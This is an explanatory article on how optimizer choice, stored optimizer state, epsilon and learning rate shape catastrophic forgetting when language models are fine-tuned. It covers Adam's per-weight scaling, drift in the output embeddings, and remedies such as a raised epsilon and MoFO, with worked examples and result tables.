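# How optimizer choice, optimizer state and training precision affect what a model retains

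## Optimizers, their stored state, and how forgetting is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behavior comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining on a very large general corpus gives the model most of its command of language and facts. During fine-tuning, developers continue training the same weights on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as worked math problems or examples of how to refuse a harmful request.

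Fine-tuning a model on math problems can make it worse at answering general questions, or make it comply with requests it used to refuse. Researchers call the severe form of this loss catastrophic forgetting, and have studied it since McCloskey and Cohen reported it in 1989. The loss depends partly on the new data and partly on how training turns that data into weight changes: the update rule, the values the rule stores between steps, the step size and the number format.

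### One training step

A training program draws a batch of examples, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the correct tokens a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change to the weights. The program repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a new batch.

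In the rules below, w stands for the weights, g for the current gradient and η for the learning rate, which scales every step and usually rises and falls over a run according to a schedule. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule:

```
w ← w − ηg
```

SGD stores nothing between steps. A weight whose gradient is a thousand times smaller than its neighbor's moves a thousand times less.

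SGD with momentum adds a buffer b, which starts at zero and accumulates past gradients. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, the rule is

```
b ← μb + g
w ← w − ηb
```

where μ, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the gradient stays the same for many steps, b grows to ten times g. The stored state is one number per weight. Even this simple rule has variants: Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, put the learning rate inside the buffer (b ← μb + ηg, then w ← w − b). The two versions match while η is constant. If η drops tenfold in the middle of a run, PyTorch's next step shrinks tenfold at once, while the other version coasts for a few steps on gradients that it scaled at the old rate.

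Most language model training uses some form of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built from two running averages:

```
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

Here m is the first moment, the running average of gradients, and v is the second moment, the running average of squared gradients. Both start at zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older values fade from each average, t is the number of steps so far, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

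The two lines with hats correct for m and v starting at zero. After the first step, m is only 0.1g and v only 0.001g², so the uncorrected ratio m/√v would be about 3.2 in size, and the first step would be about three times too long. With the correction, the ratio is exactly 1 or −1, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η. In later steps, the ratio stays near 1 in size for weights whose gradient keeps the same sign and falls toward 0 for weights whose gradient keeps changing sign. Multiplying all gradients by a constant doesn't change the step, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The learning rate therefore roughly caps how far any weight can move in one step, and a weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

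Adam stores two numbers per weight. At 32-bit precision, these take 56 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, on top of the model itself. They reflect earlier batches, with older batches counting for less.

Weight decay is a small shrinking of the weights toward zero at every step. Programmers used to get it by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, which is equivalent to decay under SGD if they rescale the penalty by the learning rate. Under Adam the equivalence fails. The penalty becomes part of the gradient, Adam divides it by √v̂ like everything else, and weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter took the decay out of the gradient and applied it separately. The result is AdamW, which stores the same two moments as Adam. In the form that PyTorch's *AdamW* uses, the last line becomes

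```
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw
```

with λ as the decay setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version the schedule scales the decay but the base learning rate does not. The difference is easy to miss and it is large: with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, PyTorch's rule shrinks each weight by one part in 10,000 per step, and the original rule, before any scheduling, by one part in ten.

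The newest of the common optimizers is Muon, from Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*. SGD and Adam treat a weight matrix as a long list of separate numbers. Muon treats it as a matrix. Any matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called its singular value; in symbols, B = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the strengths. Muon keeps a momentum buffer B, discards the strengths and moves the weights by roughly UVᵀ:

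```
B ← μB + g
O ← NS(B) ≈ UVᵀ
w ← w − ηO − ηλw
```

NS stands for Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix multiplications that approximates UVᵀ without computing the singular value decomposition of B. If B has singular values of 10 and 0.1, SGD with momentum moves the weights a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them about equally far in both.

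*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) points out that Muon halves the optimizer state, because it stores one buffer where Adam stores two. Muon applies only to the weight matrices of the hidden layers. PyTorch's documentation tells users to train embeddings and biases with a standard optimizer such as AdamW, so a "Muon run" usually combines two update rules with two kinds of state. PyTorch also offers two ways of adjusting the step size to the shape of the matrix. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, one produces steps 6.4 times as large as the other at the same nominal learning rate, so readers can't tell how large the steps were unless a paper reports the adjustment as well as the learning rate.

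### What counts as forgetting

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as the rise in the old task's loss:

```
F = L(weights after new training) − L(weights before new training)
```

where L is the loss on the old task. The word has a broader use too, for any loss of performance or behavior that the model had before further training, and retention is the part that remains. Experimenters have several ways to put a number on it, and these do not always agree.

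Loss on old data is the measure that most closely follows the definition of forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2-small models (about 123 million weights) on a web corpus, fine-tuned them on other data, and then measured the loss on held-out text from the original corpus. This measure is sensitive to small changes, but it requires the old data, which outsiders seldom have, and a rise in average loss does not show which abilities got worse.

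Researchers usually use benchmark scores as a substitute for measuring forgetting directly. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on math with Adam, the model's average score on five commonsense tests fell from 63.5 to 56.8. They had excluded tests that showed negligible forgetting, which is sensible for comparing methods but makes the drop look larger than it would over a random set of tests.

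Averages can also hide losses. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and after fine-tuning gets 12 of those wrong and 12 others right, its score is still 60 even though it has lost a fifth of its earlier correct answers. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compares answers question by question, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and the reverse as a gain. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) similarly measures retention only on questions the model got right at the start, and drops one test that had too few of them to give a stable rate.

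Research on small networks has often measured forgetting by accuracy on the old task. Experimenters train a network on one task until it masters it, train it on a second, then test it on the first again. Speed of relearning is an older measure that goes back to Ebbinghaus's work on human memory. Experimenters retrain the network on the first task and record how much faster it masters the task than it did originally. A network can have low accuracy on the old task and still relearn it quickly if the old knowledge is damaged but easy to restore.

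Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, found that the ranking of optimizers depends on how forgetting is measured. They trained shallow networks to recognize two classes of handwritten digits, then two others, then repeated both phases. Of the four optimizers they tested, RMSProp, a relative of Adam that keeps only the second moment, had the best accuracy on the old task, but plain SGD had the best relearning speed. On a dataset of clothing images, old-task accuracy fell below 0.001 for all four optimizers, so that measure could not distinguish them, though relearning speed still could. They also tried two measures that work within a single task: how much the network's internal activations overlap between examples, and how much an update on one example changes the error on another. The ranking varied with these measures too.

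The natural way to measure safety is to send the model a set of harmful requests and report either how often it refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share of requests it answers harmfully. These rates track what people care about, but a large change in one can be hard to see in a broader average. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) measures retention over nine categories, including refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). If all nine count equally, a 45-point drop in refusals alone lowers the average by only 5 points.

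### Comparing optimizers at equal new learning

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes two extremes. With a learning rate of zero, the model forgets nothing but also learns nothing, while more trainable weights, a higher learning rate and more steps maximize learning. Real runs fall between these extremes, so if a model forgets less when trained with optimizer A than with optimizer B, it may only be because it learned less with A.

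The remedy is to compare the two where they have learned the same amount. The learning-forgetting frontier does this across a range by showing the least forgetting a method achieves at each level of new learning, over all the settings tried. Liu and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning with each method at several learning rates, testing intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as well as the final one, and keeping only the points that no other point of the same method beat on both learning and forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses a looser filter and keeps every model within two accuracy points of the frontier.

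An invented example shows why one run per method will not do. Two methods each run at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Method A: new-task accuracy | Method A: old accuracy lost | Method B: new-task accuracy | Method B: old accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 12 | 78 | 6 |
| Medium | 78 | 3 | 74 | 4 |
| Low | 70 | 1 | 66 | 2 |

For every result in B's columns, A has a setting that learns at least as much and forgets less. For example, A reaches 78 on the new task at the medium rate and loses 3 points, while B reaches 78 at the high rate and loses 6. Tuning each method only for the new task hides this because it selects the high rate for both. At that rate, B scores two points lower than A on the new task but forgets half as much, so B wrongly appears to be the better method.

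LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + cBA, where B and A are thin matrices and c is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, this means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced that finding when they compared each method only at its best learning rate for the new task. When they also included lower learning rates, full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer learned more and forgot less than LoRA in both GPT-2-small and Llama-2-7B.

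Choosing a training setting by new-task score alone can lead to much more forgetting. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two settings of the same method. The setting that scored 1.03 points higher on the new task scored 9.27 points lower on old abilities. Their tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question.

Frontiers also have weaknesses. A coarse grid of learning rates can miss a method's best settings, and a method that gets more runs has more chances to look good. A frontier also shows what someone can achieve by tuning with old abilities in mind, while a user who runs one default setting may get a result well inside the curve. The comparison also has to hold other protections against forgetting fixed, especially replay, which mixes old training data into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay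 let a model train at a high learning rate while forgetting little, so if only one optimizer is run with replay, the comparison mostly measures the effect of replay.

### Why two equal changes can do unequal damage

A short derivation explains why settings that learn equally can forget so unequally. Let w₀ be the weights before fine-tuning, Δ the total change that fine-tuning makes, and L the old loss. For small Δ, a Taylor expansion gives

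```
L(w₀ + Δ) ≈ L(w₀) + sᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ
```

Here s is the slope of the old loss at w₀. H is its curvature, a table (the Hessian) that records how the slope along each weight changes as any weight moves. If the old training had converged, w₀ lies at the bottom of a valley, the slope there is about zero, and the middle term drops out. Subtract L(w₀) from both sides and what remains is the forgetting:

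```
F ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ
```

In words, forgetting is about half of the change in weights, times the curvature of the old loss, times the change in weights again.

If a model has two weights, and the old loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, then changing the first by a and the second by b gives F ≈ ½(100a² + b²). Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, and moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005. The two updates have the same length, but the first raises the old loss a hundred times as much. Doubling the length of either update quadruples the rise. In a language model, a rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 39 percent, and a rise of 0.005 means that it falls by about half a percent. If both updates improve the new task equally, only the frontier would distinguish them.

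The formula does not include the optimizer. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) states that the old loss depends on the displacement of the weights and the curvature along it, however the displacement was produced. The fine-tuning optimizer, its stored state, its learning rate and its rounding errors can therefore affect forgetting only by changing Δ. Choices made during pretraining can also affect forgetting by helping to determine where the model ends up and how sharply the old loss curves there.

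Mirzadeh and colleagues use the same formula to derive a ceiling on forgetting, which is half the largest curvature times the squared length of Δ. The largest curvature is a common measure of sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. In the example, the ceiling for any update of length 0.1 is 0.5, and only the move along the steep axis reaches it. In a model with millions of weights, most updates barely line up with the steepest direction, so the ceiling is usually far too high, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

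They tested the idea on small image classifiers that learned two tasks in turn, with and without a training regime that favors wide, flat valleys. Average forgetting was 1.61 when both tasks used the flat-valley regime and 19.37 when neither did. The regime helped more on the first task than on the second, since forgetting was 4.77 when only the first task used it and 12.45 when only the second did. The evidence for language models is more limited. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same formula to models fine-tuned on safety tasks and finds lower curvature for the task that led to less forgetting, but it estimates the curvature from only 50 training examples.

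The formula's weak step is dropping the slope. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the slope's contribution in small image networks (under 300,000 weights) early in training on a second task. When forgetting was slow and the network had learned the old task to at least 97 percent accuracy, the slope accounted for 25 to 35 percent of the estimated damage. When the network had reached only 78 percent accuracy, the share was 57 percent. A safety behavior that a developer instills in a brief final stage of training may be closer to the second case, though nobody has shown this for refusals. The formula is useful for explaining why direction matters, but less precise for predicting how much a given model will forget.

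### In what sense the settings are hidden

A file of released weights contains the model's final weights but does not show how training reached them. PyTorch saves the optimizer's state separately from the weights, in an object that holds the running averages and settings such as learning rate and weight decay. A developer who publishes only the weights therefore leaves out the optimizer's state.

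Some training choices can be partly inferred from a model's weights. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it gives Δ, which Qu and colleagues used to compare how far Adam and Muon had moved a model. The pretraining optimizer also affects the weights. In the GPT-2-small models of Liu and colleagues, the average stable rank of the weight matrices, roughly a count of their strong directions, was 66 after AdamW and 115 after Muon. An investigator might guess the optimizer from the stable rank. The learning rate is harder to guess, because a long run with small steps and a short run with large ones can end equally far from the start. It is harder still to tell whether the developer kept or discarded the stored moments.

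Tests of a finished model measure only its current behavior. They don't measure the curvature of the loss, and a drop in score doesn't show whether the data or the optimizer caused it. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer influences what kind of solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there. Two models could get the same scores on the same refusal tests even if the curvature in the direction of the next round of fine-tuning is 100 for one and 1 for the other. The difference would show up only after fine-tuning.

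## How Adam's per-parameter scaling moves weights that SGD leaves alone

Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, have often favored plain SGD over Adam. In 2021, Ashley and colleagues ran the first formal comparison of the common optimizers in this setting, testing SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam on four problems. Two used images, of handwritten digits and of clothing. The other two were simulations: Mountain Car, in which a weak car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, and Acrobot, in which a double pendulum swings itself upright. In both simulations, a fixed rule chose the actions, and the network only predicted how many steps remained.

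The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 100 units for the image problems, one of 50 units for Mountain Car, and two of 32 and 256 units for Acrobot. They learned from one example at a time. An image phase ended once running accuracy held at 90 percent for five steps, and on the digits no phase took more than about 200 examples on average. Each optimizer had its own learning rate, chosen without regard to retention. For the images it was the rate that finished all four phases in the fewest steps, and for the simulations it was the rate with the lowest prediction error over the run.

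Counting each measure on each problem separately gives eleven usable rankings of the optimizers. SGD came first or second in nine of them, RMSProp and SGD with momentum in six each, and Adam in one. Ashley and colleagues concluded that people who worry about forgetting should use SGD without momentum and avoid Adam.

The digits results complicate that advice, because SGD led on relearning speed but RMSProp led on old-task accuracy. SGD's lead is also partly due to its slow start. It needed 106 steps to learn the first task and 52 to relearn it, while RMSProp needed 60 and then 49, so RMSProp relearned the task in slightly fewer steps but improved by a smaller ratio. Adam took longer the second time, going from 83 steps to 136. Both measures count against Adam, but SGD is the best choice only if relearning speed matters more than old-task accuracy.

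RMSProp also divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, but it did not do as badly as Adam, so this scaling alone does not seem enough to cause forgetting. Momentum seems at least as likely a cause in these small networks. With momentum set to 0.81, SGD learned the digits in 122 steps and later relearned them in 107, but at 0.99 it took 250 steps to learn them and 806 to relearn them.

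In a later experiment, the ranking of SGD and Adam depended on the number of training passes. Frati, Traft and colleagues (2025) trained a small convolutional network on 100 handwritten characters in sequence, one image at a time, in *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning*. After one pass through the characters, SGD reached 65.5 percent accuracy and Adam 28.0 percent. After two more passes, Adam reached 85.8 percent and SGD 76.7 percent. The extra passes revisited every character, so the later scores reflect relearning as well as retention.

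Frati and colleagues also tracked the loss on each character separately while training only the network's last layer. With SGD, training on one character barely changed the loss on characters the network had not yet reached. With Adam at the same nominal learning rate, those losses rose sharply because Adam was changing weights that had little to do with the current character.

### A worked example with two weights

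Suppose that the new data give weight A a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and weight B a steady gradient of 10⁻². When a gradient stays constant, Adam's corrected first moment equals the gradient and the square root of its second moment equals the gradient's size, so the step is

```
step = η · g / (|g| + ε)
```

SGD's step is simply ηg. The table gives the size of each step as a multiple of the learning rate η.

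| Rule | Step for A (gradient 10⁻⁶) | Step for B (gradient 10⁻²) | B's step divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.01 |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 100 |

Suppose weight A has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and weight B has one of 10⁻². SGD moves B ten thousand times as far as A, while Adam at its default ε moves them almost equally far. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts A's step by a factor of about 100 and B's by about one percent. Besides preventing division by zero, ε therefore acts as a threshold. Weights with gradients well above ε take full steps, and those with gradients well below it take steps in proportion to the gradient, as under SGD.

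Whether moving A does harm depends on the curvature of the old loss. Suppose the curvature is 100 along A and 1 along B, as before, and each optimizer runs until B has moved by 0.1. SGD will have moved A by 0.00001, which raises the old loss by 0.000000005. Adam will have moved A by 0.099, which raises the old loss by 0.49, compared with 0.005 from moving B. The gain on the new task is roughly gradient times distance, so moving B lowers the new loss by about 0.001, while Adam's movement of A lowers it by only about 0.0000001. If the curvatures were reversed, Adam's extra movement would be nearly harmless.

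The example depends on steady gradients, since Adam hardly moves a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign. A gradient of exactly zero has no effect under either rule, because Adam only rescales the gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) makes this point in matrix form by approximating Adam's update as the gradient multiplied by a diagonal matrix. This matrix changes how strongly one example's update affects another but creates no new path between them.

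Equal steps are also a large part of why people train language models with Adam. The k-th most common token in a text appears with frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law), so rare tokens together make up much of the text. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that SGD learns these tokens slowly while Adam does not. It proves for a simple dataset that plain gradient descent is slow on rare classes, while a rule that uses only the gradient's sign learns at a speed that does not depend on frequency. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) lists other explanations of Adam's advantage, including unusually noisy gradients and uneven curvature. If the rare-token explanation is right, pretraining benefits from the same scaling that can do harm in fine-tuning.

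How much SGD changes weights depends on its settings. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier from random weights of different sizes and checked whether the starting size still affected the finished network. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points with the starting size under SGD and by 4.3 points under Adam. With a standard SGD recipe that included momentum, weight decay and a learning rate a hundred times higher, the spread fell to zero. They studied traces of random starting weights rather than learned skills, but the result suggests that the choice of optimizer alone does not explain what a network retains.

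### Output embeddings of tokens missing from the new data

Language models contain a large group of weights in the position of weight A. The last layer holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. To predict the next token, the model summarizes the text so far as a vector h, multiplies h by every row to get a score for each token, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, begin with the gradient for the row of token t, where p is the probability the model gave to that token:

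```
(p − 1) h    if t is the correct next token
p h          if it is not
```

Training pulls a token's output row toward the hidden state h when that token is correct and pushes it away otherwise. If a token never appears in the new data, training pushes its row away at every position in the text. Each push is tiny because the model already gives the token a low probability, but the direction hardly changes. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B (about 500 million weights) on Korean text, 85,143 of its 151,936 output rows belonged to tokens that were never the correct next token.

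An input embedding, the row that a model looks up when it reads a token, receives a gradient only when that token occurs. In the five models that store input and output embeddings separately, between 35 and 51 percent of the input embedding weights received no gradient during the Korean training, while every output embedding weight did receive one.

Han and colleagues measured how far weights travel over 120 steps. In Pythia-410M, the average path of the weights with the smallest gradients (a root second moment below 10⁻⁶) was 72 percent as long as that of the weights with the largest (above 10⁻⁴), although their gradients were at least a hundred times smaller. The small-gradient weights also moved more consistently, with a net displacement of 0.70 of their path length against 0.29 for the large-gradient weights, so they probably ended up farther from where they started. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴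 shortened the small-gradient weights' path by a factor of 49 and the large-gradient weights' path by a factor of less than two, which is close to the pattern in the two-weight example.

To find out which weight changes cause forgetting, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at its pretrained values while training the rest. They trained six models of up to 1.4 billion weights with AdamW on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code. In five of the models, freezing the small-gradient part of the output embeddings removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean as well as they did without freezing, or slightly better. Freezing the small-gradient weights elsewhere changed forgetting by less than 3 percent in either direction. Disabling weight decay in two models made no clear difference.

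Han and colleagues' numbers don't fully support their conclusion that forgetting and learning occupy separate parts of the network. In TinyLlama-1.1B, freezing the weights with larger gradients in the body of the network (everything except the embeddings) removed 57 percent of the forgetting, but it also reduced new learning by 13.5 percent. Freezing the output rows removed 37 percent of the forgetting. These shares can add up to more than 100 percent because freezing one group changes how the others train. A more cautious reading is that the output rows account for the part of forgetting that a developer can prevent without giving up new learning.

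### Raising ε on one layer

Han and colleagues propose raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer and keeping the usual 10⁻⁸ everywhere else. The typical root second moment in that layer is between 1 and 8 times 10⁻⁸, so the default ε barely slows these weights, while the raised one shrinks their steps to less than a thousandth of their size. Rows for tokens that occur in the new text have larger gradients, so their steps shrink less. The table shows the Korean runs for the seven models that trained stably. Each row compares runs with and without the change, using the same learning rate and amount of text.

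| Model | Rise in old loss, default ε | Rise in old loss, raised ε | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
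| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

For Pythia-410M, a loss rise of 0.664 means that the typical probability of the correct English or code token fell by almost half. With the raised ε, it fell by about 31 percent. The two largest models forgot little even without the raised ε, so the high percentages for them represent small amounts. Longer training brings more forgetting, though. In separate runs of Pythia-6.9B on 160 million tokens, the loss rise reached 0.305, and the raised ε removed 62 percent of it.

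The 410M row is less reliable than it looks. It averages three training runs that differ only in random seed. When Han and colleagues ran six, the average reduction dropped to 32.7 percent, below the range of 39.4 to 67.9 percent they report for the seven models. The average change in new learning went from a 10.9 percent gain to a 7.0 percent loss. Two of the six runs recovered little and also learned less Korean.

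Pythia-160M is missing from the table because it collapsed. At the learning rate the selection rule picked for it, 3 × 10⁻⁴, its loss on old text rose by 3.1, making correct tokens about 22 times less likely. Raising ε increased forgetting by another 22 percent. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same model forgot far less, and raising ε reduced that forgetting by 74 percent. Raising ε can therefore limit drift in a run that is otherwise working, but it does not fix a run whose learning rate is too high.

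Lower loss could reflect better-calibrated probabilities without any gain in ability, so Han and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B on five multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks after training it on math with 1 percent replay. The average score fell from 65.9 to 62.7 with the default ε, but only to 65.4 with ε raised to 10⁻⁵.

Other ways of limiting updates to the layer work about as well. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, cutting the learning rate of the embeddings to a tenth removed 67.5 percent of the forgetting, and raising their ε to 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed 66.7 percent. In another comparison on the same model, with a little replay, freezing a random 96.6 percent of the output rows removed 66 percent of the forgetting, and freezing the same number of rows with the rarest tokens removed 68 percent. Freezing random rows reduced new learning by 4.4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent when the rows were chosen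 by rarity. Retention therefore depends mostly on how much of the layer is frozen, while the choice of rows affects how much new learning is lost.

All of these runs used AdamW. Han and colleagues did not train the same models with SGD, so their evidence about Adam's role comes from changing ε and measuring distances. That evidence does not show that switching to SGD would help, and in language models pretrained with AdamW, further training with SGD has caused more forgetting than further training with AdamW.

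The output layer also matters for LoRA, which normally leaves that layer frozen. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a standard LoRA run raised the old loss by 0.121. When Han and colleagues also trained the output layer at the same learning rate, the loss rose by 2.820, or 23 times as much. Raising ε on that layer reduced the rise to 0.252. LoRA's retention may come partly from leaving this layer frozen, though the low rank also helps. At LoRA's high learning rate, training all of TinyLlama except the output layer raised the old loss by 5.13.

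### Why later repair fails

Moving the drifted rows back after training reverses little of the forgetting, which suggests that the drift doesn't do the damage by itself. Han and colleagues found that the rows of absent tokens move mostly together, with 66 to 81 percent of their squared movement along one shared direction, so they tried subtracting that direction. At the best strength, this recovered 0.7 percent of the forgetting in OLMo-2-1B, 2.5 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.6 percent in Pythia-1.4B. Subtracting it completely undid between 8 and 134 percent of the new learning. In runs with some replay, restoring whole rows to their old values recovered at most 3.5 percent of the forgetting.

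Han and colleagues' explanation is that the network adapts while the rows drift, and some of the movement in those rows offsets the shared push and protects the old abilities. When they removed all of the rows' movement except the shared push, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. A repair that removes the drift leaves the compensating movement in place, even though the push it offset is gone.

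The failed repair also limits what we can conclude from the freezing experiments. Removing the shared drift from a finished model barely changes how much it has forgotten, so the damage isn't simply a reversible change to those rows. Preventing the drift helps because it changes the course of training, possibly in other layers too. Han and colleagues looked for compensating changes in the body of the network and found a correlation just short of the threshold they had set in advance.

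Less selective repairs work better. Moving every weight in Qwen2.5-0.5B halfway back toward its pretrained value undid 81 percent of the forgetting, but also 30 percent of the new learning. Moving the weights 5 percent of the way back undid 11 percent of the forgetting and 1 percent of the new learning.

### When the new data resemble the old

Korean is close to the worst case for a model trained mostly on English. Han and colleagues define a corpus's vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in old text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, it is 63 percent for Korean, 56 percent for code and 34 percent for math. Pythia-410M's forgetting follows the same order, at 0.657, 0.080 and 0.043. Part of the gap between Korean and the others comes from the learning rate, which was more than three times as high in the Korean runs. Computing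 vocabulary deficiency requires only counting tokens. It correctly ranked the three datasets by forgetting in each of three models, but it did not predict how much different models would forget.

Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers) allows a closer comparison because the Alpaca dataset has a Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. On KoAlpaca, raising ε removed 30 percent of the forgetting in Pythia-410M, 33 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 43 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B. On English Alpaca, it removed 15, 6 and 6 percent, respectively. When the vocabulary is familiar, few output rows lack a correct answer, and most of the forgetting comes from the body of the network.

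Raising ε in the body reduces forgetting on English Alpaca, but it may also reduce new learning. It removed 36 percent of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B with almost no loss of new learning, and 33 percent in Pythia-1.4B with a 6.7 percent loss. An output row for an absent token has nothing to learn from the new data, whereas a weight in the body may serve both the old task and the new one. Much ordinary fine-tuning, including training on English examples of refusals, is probably closer to Alpaca than to the Korean data, so developers shouldn't expect the large reductions in the table to carry over to it.

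### MoFO: moving only the weights with the largest momentum

An earlier remedy limits the whole network's movement. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MoFO*, let Adam compute both of its moments as usual, but then move only the weights with the largest first moments:

```
w ← w − η · keep · m̂ / √v̂
```

Here "keep" is 1 for the top 5 to 15 percent of weights in each weight matrix, ranked by the size of m, and 0 for the rest. The selection is redone at every step, so more than 15 percent of the weights can move over a whole run. In the two-weight example, a rule that keeps the top half would give B its full Adam step and leave A unchanged. MoFO scales the steps of the selected weights as Adam does, but its selection favors weights with large gradients, much as SGD does.

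Chen and colleagues started from the observation that models tend to forget more when they end up farther from their pretrained weights. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M with Adam and with Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount. The two reached similar fine-tuning losses, but Adam ended only about 20 percent as far from the start and forgot less. This fits the mechanism, since Lion is the extreme case of the equal steps in the two-weight example. However, Chen and colleagues give only one learning rate for the comparison. Lion's steps are generally longer than Adam's at the same rate, so a lower rate for Lion might have narrowed the gap.

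They also give a small example in which sparse updates help. The old loss is ½(x² + y²), with the pretrained model at its minimum (0, 0), and the new loss is (x − 1)²(y − 1)², which is zero wherever x = 1 or y = 1. Adam changes both weights equally and arrives at (1, 1), where the old loss is 1. MoFO changes one weight and stops at (1, 0), where the old loss is 0.5. SGD would follow the same diagonal path as Adam because the two gradients are equal, so the example supports moving fewer weights but is not evidence against Adam's scaling in particular.

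In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 39,500 math problems. To test whether the choice of weights matters, they compared MoFO with three other ways of picking 10 percent of the weights at each step. The general ability score in the table is an average over commonsense, factual and coding tests.

| Weights that move at each step | Math score | General ability |
|---|---|---|
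| None (before fine-tuning) | 13.7 | 43.9 |
| All (ordinary Adam) | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Random 10% | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| Largest gradients | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Largest m/√v | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| Largest m (MoFO) | 45.4 | 45.5 |

Even updating a random selection of weights protected general ability. The selection rule mainly affected how much math the model learned, much as the choice of frozen rows did in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Picking weights by m/√v, which sets the size of Adam's step, worked less well than picking them by m alone. Weights with tiny but steady gradients have a large m/√v and a small m, so picking by the ratio can select weights that do little for the new task. With its best settings, MoFO scored 47.7 on math and 44.3 on general ability, 1.7 points lower than ordinary Adam on math and 6 points higher on general ability.

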